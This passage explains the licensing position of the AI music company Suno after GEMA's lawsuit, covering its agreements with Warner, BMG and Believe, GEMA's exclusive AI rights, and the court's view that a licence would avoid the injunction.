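A record company's permission to use the recording would also not be enough. Suno has agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe, which distributes music by independent artists and labels. These agreements cover some compositions. ArtistDirect reports that BMG contributed publishing repertoire as well as recordings, and Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) quotes Warner as saying that songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno.

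There is no sign that any of these agreements covers the rights GEMA sued over. The composers and publishers who signed GEMA's extra agreements gave it the exclusive right to use their works in AI systems, including for training and in outputs. If GEMA's agreements are valid, as the court accepted, a record company or publisher could not license the same rights to Suno on its own. Music Business Worldwide's report on the v6 launch listed GEMA among Suno's opponents, along with the Danish collecting society Koda and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN, which have also sued.

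A licence from GEMA would make it legally unnecessary to remove the songs. In paragraph 307, the court rejected Suno's argument that an injunction would be disproportionate, noting that Suno could avoid the ban by taking a licence. GEMA offers a licensing model for AI companies. A developer that cannot prove a song is absent from its model may find it easier to license the song than to remove it.
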